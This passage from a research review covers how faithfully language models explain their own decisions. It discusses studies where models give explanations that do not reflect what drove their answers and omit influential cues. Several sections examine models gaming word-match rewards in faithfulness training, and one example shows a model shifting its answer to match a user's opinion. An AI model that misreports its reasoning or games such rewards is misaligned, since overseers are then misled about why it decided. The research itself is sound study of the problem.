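Some explanations gave an out-of-place term a meaning that fit the trial. When the treatment was a SIM card, one model generated an explanation that the term might mean "a type of flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material". The model seems to have invented this apparent background knowledge to fit a label that the reported results had already determined. Another model calculated percentages for "the ladder arm" of a trial without noting that the treatment was odd. In a few cases, the reasoning did include an objection, for instance that cocaine would not be part of a treatment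 for HIV.

### Naming a law and applying it

Legal explanations make the background knowledge unusually easy to identify because they name the article, precedent or clause that is supposed to decide the case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, required seven open models to name this authority, and the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of their outputs. The researchers then swapped the authority and kept the facts of the case the same.

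Suppose prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model might first decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. It should answer yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3.

Swaps like this changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and task. Rewording the question while keeping the law the same changed only 14% to 23% of verdicts in the European cases, so the models were responding to more than the wording.

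An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the right answers differ. In ContractNLI, where the model decides whether a confidentiality agreement entails a given obligation, the verdict should have changed in all of these cases but did so in only 50% to 67%. With only 12 such cases per model, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the models clearly failed to follow the change in many of them.

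The figures were lowest on CaseHOLD, where the model reads an excerpt from a US court decision and picks the legal holding that fits. Replacing the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22% of a model's answers, and one model's answers didn't change at all. This is weaker evidence against the explanations, because the rest of the excerpt may contain enough to identify the holding. Still, if a model would choose the same holding without the precedent it names, its explanation doesn't show that the precedent affected the choice.

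### Making the stated conditions decide

A builder can test explanations this way while the system is running. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses retrieved evidence to sort alerts about possible money laundering. The system must also state what change would reverse its decision, and a separate check tests whether that change does. With retrieval alone, the stated change reversed the decision at a rate of 0.41. Adding the checks raised this rate to 0.58, so many of the stated changes still failed to reverse the decision. The checks also raised a score for how well explanations respond to the removal of evidence, from 0.57 to 0.76.

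*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) goes further and uses a solver, rather than a language model, to decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. In its system, VERDICT, a language model translates the trial's requirements into logical formulas and extracts the matching values from the patient's record. The solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then makes the decision, and a language model puts the result into words.

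VERDICT represents background knowledge as explicit policies for missing information. For example, a policy might be to assume that a patient doesn't have a condition if the record doesn't mention it. VERDICT marks each value as observed in the record, filled in by a policy, or unresolved, so the reader can see which parts of the decision rest on assumptions.

The solver also finds the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision. If a trial accepts only stage IV cancer and a patient with stage III meets every other requirement, the explanation gives the stage as the deciding condition, because changing it to IV would make the patient eligible. Within the formulas, these changes always reverse the decision, because the solver calculates both the decision and the changes from the same formulas. On two benchmarks with 552 and 363 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT was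 also more accurate than the systems it was compared with, including language models that decided eligibility directly.

The same method would ground the bicycle explanation. Given the rule that people competing in a bicycle race are riding bikes, a solver can derive the hypothesis from the premise. Without the rule it can't, because it has no associations between "bicycle" and "bikes" to use instead, so the label becomes "neutral".

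The guarantee covers the formulas but not the language model's translation. If the model records stage III for a patient whose chart has stage IV, the solver's derivation will be valid but its decision will be wrong, and the explanation will accurately show how that decision was derived. VERDICT links each requirement to its source text and each observed value to the evidence for it, so a doctor who notices the wrong stage can find where it came from and rerun the decision.

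## Training language models to explain themselves faithfully

A solver's explanation matches its decision by design, but a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to reflect what determined its answer. Developers can try to train language models to produce explanations that do.

The usual training material, gold explanations written by people, is unsuitable for teaching faithfulness. Annotators explain the correct label and know nothing about the model that will learn from their explanations. A classifier that reasons soundly about the bicycle race and one that only matches words would learn the same explanation, which would be faithful only for the first. Imitation would be even worse for the classifier that treats every nurse as a woman, which would mostly learn to give other reasons because few annotators would write down that false rule.

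The signal for training a model to explain itself faithfully has to come from the model's own behavior. Cheah and colleagues point out that a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's, so researchers can't prepare one set of reference explanations and reuse it for every model. Even a set made for one model can go out of date during training, because training changes the model. Using an outside judge to reward explanations for supporting the correct label doesn't solve the problem either, since this favors persuasive explanations and may discourage a model from disclosing a bias.

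### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Cheah and colleagues turned the insertion test into a reward. Their method has six steps.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer. In one illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that the reason is to be helpful, not to take credit.
2. Insert a random adjective or adverb, such as "secretly" before "stayed late", or add an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The opinions always favor a wrong answer.
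3. Ask again. If the answer changes, for instance to taking credit, the insertion was influential.
4. Show the model the altered question and its new answer, and have it write 16 explanations.
5. Give an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or omits a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.
6. Adjust the model so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely.

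Half of the training examples had influential insertions and half had harmless ones, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn only 0.5 on average.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. They held out ComVE and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table shows the correlation between influence and mention. For each trained model in the table, training and testing used the same kind of insertion.

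| Model and insertion | New questions, before training | New questions, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains on new questions from the training tasks are large. Cheah and colleagues also say the training generalizes consistently to other tasks, but the table doesn't support this for inserted words, where the correlation on held-out tasks stayed below 0.1. The 0.691 figure comes from one model and one kind of insertion.

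Opinions may generalize better than random words because they allow a shortcut that random words don't. When the model writes its explanation, it has both the opinion and its own answer in its context. Since the opinion always favors a wrong answer, an answer that agrees with it has probably changed because of it. A model could do well by mentioning the opinion whenever the two agree, and an outsider who knew nothing about the model could apply the same rule.

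Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. The main exception was a correlation of 0.178 for Llama. According to the paper's text, this model was trained on words and tested on opinions, but the results table lists the reverse. Cheah and colleagues see the result as a hint that the model learned an abstract rule about disclosing influences, but the hint is weak because Qwen did not show the same effect.

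### Detecting an influence without stating it

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Qwen's answers reached a correlation of 0.55 with the truth for words and about 0.6 for opinions. But these models' explanations of their decisions still tended to be generic, and some stated that the word had no effect.

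A model can therefore learn to recognize an influence without mentioning it in its explanations. Recognizing the influence may not require self-knowledge, because some words, like "secretly", are likely to change almost any model's answer. Training a different model on the same yes-or-no labels would help show how much this ability depends on self-knowledge.

### Did the models game the reward?

Cheah and colleagues checked for two shortcuts. The first was copying large parts of the question so that the explanation would include the insertion. They found no significant increase in copying among explanations that correctly mentioned an influential insertion. The second was writing less to avoid mentioning harmless insertions. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which could leave out context that a reader needs.

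Another problem is that the reward depends on a word match, as one of the paper's examples shows. In the question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and Llama first answered that Remy would give them in an organized fashion. Inserting "tutorially" before "organized" changed Llama's answer to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organized in a tutorial fashion. This explanation contradicts the new answer but received the full reward because it contains "tutorially".

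The scoring can also reject a good explanation. Adding "smilingly" to a hypothesis about a model at a photo shoot changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen explained that the premise didn't mention smiling, which accounts well for the change, but the explanation received no credit because it didn't contain the exact word "smilingly". Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from explanations repeating the inserted words exactly.

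Another limitation is that the researchers determined which insertions were influential before training and didn't update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the correlation may have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted toward the old labels. They didn't measure this drift or its effect on accuracy.

### One-word explanations from deletion

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built an answer key for each model by deletion. They blanked out one word of the input at a time and measured the effect on the predicted label:

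influence of a word = p(label | full input) − p(label | input with the word blanked out)

This is comprehensiveness applied to a single word. The word with the largest influence became the target explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the target is "hate". They also trained separate models to explain in two other styles, one that blanks out the word ("I [REDACTED] waking up early") and one that replaces it to reverse the label ("I love waking up early").

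The models were two sizes of Tulu-2, an older family based on Llama 2. Each was trained on about 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 general instruction examples to preserve its other abilities. An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it indicated changed the label. The table shows the share of faithful explanations when the models named one word.

| Model and task | Before training | After training on correct labels | After training on one-word explanations |
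|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 12.6% | 30.0% |
| 7B, SNLI | 19.9% | 16.1% | 45.7% |
| 7B, news topics | 24.8% | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| 13B, sentiment of tweets | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| 13B, SNLI | 17.7% | 18.2% | 29.9% |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5% | 9.9% | 28.1% |

Explanations improved in five of the six cases, while training on correct labels hardly helped. The scores look low partly because the test is strict. Blanking out one influential word may leave the label unchanged, as with the review that was both "superb" and "brilliant". Even the target explanations for tweets passed only 30% to 34% of the time.

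The skill partly transferred. Training the larger model to name words in tweets raised its score by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news. The model named words like "hate" for tweets and "Iraq" or "Google" for news, so it hadn't just memorized a list of emotional words. It also improved at the other two explanation styles without training on them. But models trained on those two styles did poorly at explaining unfamiliar tasks.

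The larger model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65% on SNLI and from 82% to 60% on news when it learned to name words, although Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. A less reliable classifier may change its label more easily when a word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score without improving the explanations. The results for tweets are more convincing because accuracy rose there.

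### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Out-of-date labels are less of a problem than they seem, at least under some conditions. In a study of introspective coupling, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behavior, then tested whether its new explanations described the original model or the current one.

In the main task, Qwen had to report how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". The training statements, such as "The response would change to B", came from its original answers with and without the hint. A penalty discouraged its answers to the questions themselves from changing:

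cost = error in explanations + λ × change in behavior

Some of the model's answers changed anyway. When the old and new behavior had different correct explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time, although all of its training explanations described the old behavior. The figure was 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit and 63% for decisions about whether to refuse a request based on the user's stated role. Without training, explanations were exactly right 14% to 18% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt.

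One possible reason is that the new behavior was easier to explain. To test this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the changed model's behavior and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. This supports the idea that models can have an advantage in explaining themselves.

The model could also explain behavior that it learned later. While training it to explain the effect of hints on ordinary questions, the researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations. It then correctly described the effect of hints on those questions in 90.5% of cases, and on new nonsense questions in 79.8%.

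The effect depends on how well the training explanations fit the model's current behavior. When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the explanations wrong, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% were correct. But it also appeared when they trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behavior, even though the two models behaved the same way in only 53% of cases. Llama's differences from Qwen are presumably more systematic than random errors, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the effect.

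Without the penalty on changes in behavior, the result reversed, and the explanations fit the original model better than the current one. This matters for Cheah and colleagues' results because nobody knows how far their models drifted. Guo and colleagues also gave their models a much narrower task than writing an explanation. The question named the hint, and the model only had to fill in a template.

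### Revising explanations without training

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) had models revise their own explanations without changing the models' weights. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI. Each model answered a question, explained its answer, and then used feedback to rewrite the explanation up to three times. The feedback was either the model's own free-text critique or a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer.

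They evaluated the explanations with the insertion test, using 20 insertions for each question.

| Feedback | Influential insertions left out |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| The model's own critique | 47.6% |
| Important words, chosen by the model | 37.2% |
| Important words, from attention weights | 36.0% |

The models did nearly as well with their own lists of words as with lists from attention weights. When asked directly, they could apparently identify many influential words that they had left out of their first explanations. Cheah and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting influences and stating them.

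But the insertion test doesn't penalize mentions of harmless words. The revised explanations were longer, and the word lists encouraged models to include more of the input. Length doesn't fully explain the improvement, since free-text critiques produced the longest explanations but the smallest gains. Measuring how often the revised explanations mention harmless insertions would show whether they had become more informative or just mentioned more of the input.

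### From inserted cues to general questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained larger models, including gpt-oss-120b, with simulatability as the goal. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first model would answer if the cue were removed. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and training favors the rewritten reasoning over the original.

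On SNLI, the share of influential cues that the second model could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The reasoning could also describe the cue's role instead of just mentioning it. When asked whether eating a husband's last donut was morally unacceptable, gpt-oss-120b first argued that it was. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the answer the user had suggested.

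The improvement did not extend to every kind of cue. In a test on Qwen3-235B, a score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that counted against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect.

Hase and Potts also trained models on related questions without inserted cues, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. The reasoning helps with these only if it states something general enough to apply to both questions, so this test is more relevant to background knowledge. The gains were much smaller. On SNLI, the reasoning's contribution to the second model's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mainly test knowledge, predictions did not improve. Training on either type of question, cued or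 related, did not help with the other.

### Training models to report the facts they use

None of these studies directly rewards a classifier for stating a general fact from its weights exactly when that fact affected the label. Inserting words into the input can't provide this reward, because the fact that a bicycle race requires bikes was never in the input. A model that learned to disclose every inserted adjective and every teacher's opinion could still explain its label for the nurse by pointing to the word "her".

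Pres and colleagues trained a model to report something it had learned that wasn't in the prompt. They taught it to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. They told it the probabilities for 50 coins and gave it only sequences of flips for the other 50. They then asked it to state the probabilities for 40 of those 50 and rewarded it when the stated number fit the flips it produced itself.

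For the last 10 coins, which were left out of this training, the R² between stated and actual probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. So a model can learn to report information that it picked up only from examples and that guides its output. But each report was a single number about a coin, not a fact behind a classification.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* comes closer to training on facts. For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and used the erasure method of Tutek and colleagues to remove the content of each sentence from the model's weights. A chain's score is the share of its sentences whose removal changes the answer:

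score = sentences whose removal changes the answer / all sentences

They then trained the model to prefer the chain with the highest score to the one with the lowest. For the classifier that treats all nurses as women, this could favor a chain that states the false rule over one that cites "her", because erasing the rule would change the label. However, the method can only reward stating the rule if at least one of the sampled chains states it.

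The figures in the paper imply that training on this score raised it only slightly, by about 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.03 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

One example of the effects of faithfulness training uses a question about what would improve a person's health. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip but wrote that its main benefit was often aesthetic services or stress reduction. After training, it cited the fact that rest is good for health. This explanation is more sensible, but the question came with that fact, so the example doesn't show the model reporting knowledge from its weights.

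A more direct reward could combine edits to a model's knowledge with the method of Cheah and colleagues. Researchers would change whether the model treats all nurses as women, check whether its label changes, and reward explanations that state this rule only when it affects the label. The main obstacle is the time needed to measure faithfulness. Even with a fixed set of chains, measurement was so slow that Cheah and colleagues scored all the chains before training, so they couldn't update the scores as the model changed.
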